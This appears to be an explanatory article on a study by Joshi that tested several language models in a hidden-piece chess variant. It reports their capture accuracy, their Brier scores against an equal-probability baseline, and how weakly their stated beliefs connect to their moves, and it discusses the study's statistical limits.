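Joshi tested Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite most thoroughly, in 80 games against a simple chess program. The model made 62 captures on squares where it had put the probability of finding the Regent above one half, and the Regent was there once. The other models made far fewer such captures.

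| Model | Confident captures | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 62 | 1 (2%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 14 | 2 (14%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24 | 7 (29%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash with a higher output limit | 10 | 4 (40%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 | 4 (50%) |

The samples are so small that only the first and last rows differ reliably. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the true rate could be anywhere from about 22 to 78 per cent.

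Captures are also a biased sample, as Joshi acknowledges, because a piece that the opponent leaves open to capture is less likely to be the Regent. Assigning every surviving piece the same probability gave a Brier score of 0.02 at captures, compared with 0.14 for Flash-Lite. A score that low implies that only about 2 per cent of all captures took the Regent, whatever the model believed. The single success in 62 is close to that rate, so Flash-Lite's confidence carried no information about where the Regent was.

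The result also holds beyond captures. Joshi scored every square that Flash-Lite named from the turn when royal status could first have moved. Flash-Lite's Brier score was worse than assigning equal probabilities would have produced, by 0.06 in one batch of games and 0.07 in the other, and the gap widened later in the games.

Flash-Lite's moves had no visible connection with its stated beliefs. In 91 captures on turns when it had named at least two squares, it took a piece on a named square 24 times, or 26 per cent. Joshi estimated that chance would produce 29 per cent. In one game, it gave probabilities of 70 and 20 per cent that the Regent was on two particular squares. It then captured a piece on a third square for ordinary tactical reasons and won because the Regent happened to be there, which would count as a success in a record of wins and losses.

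This is weaker evidence of a gap between belief and action than it may seem. The model may have considered a square and left it off its short list, so the list may not be its whole belief. A sensible player also has reasons to capture pieces other than suspected Regents, since taking an undefended rook is usually good chess wherever the Regent is, and the most suspicious piece may be out of reach. A better test would be to count how often the model captured a piece that it called the probable Regent on the turns when it could have done so.

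Many turns produced no usable belief. Flash-Lite gave a valid move and a valid list on 86 per cent of turns in the opening, but on only 48 per cent in the middle of the game. In ordinary chess with the same questions, the rate fell from 86 to 66 per cent, so the hidden piece accounts for part of the decline. Joshi also reports that with extended reasoning switched off, DeepSeek V4 Flash made only legal moves and played about 25 times faster at about a twenty-eighth of the cost, but only 3.8 per cent of its beliefs were in a valid form. He calls this the worst belief quality in the study, but the figure measures whether answers were correctly formatted, and a model can get the format wrong without holding a false belief.

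Royal status moved at nearly random times, and none of the predictors Joshi tested, including a tracker he built for the purpose, reliably did better than equal probabilities once a transfer was possible. The study therefore does not show that the models failed at a solvable task. Their mistake was to be confident without evidence. Joshi used only one format for beliefs, so he cannot say whether labels or sets would have led to better play. But his baseline does show that an agent that remembered only which pieces were still on the board, and treated them all alike, would have had more accurate beliefs than Flash-Lite had with its detailed probabilities.
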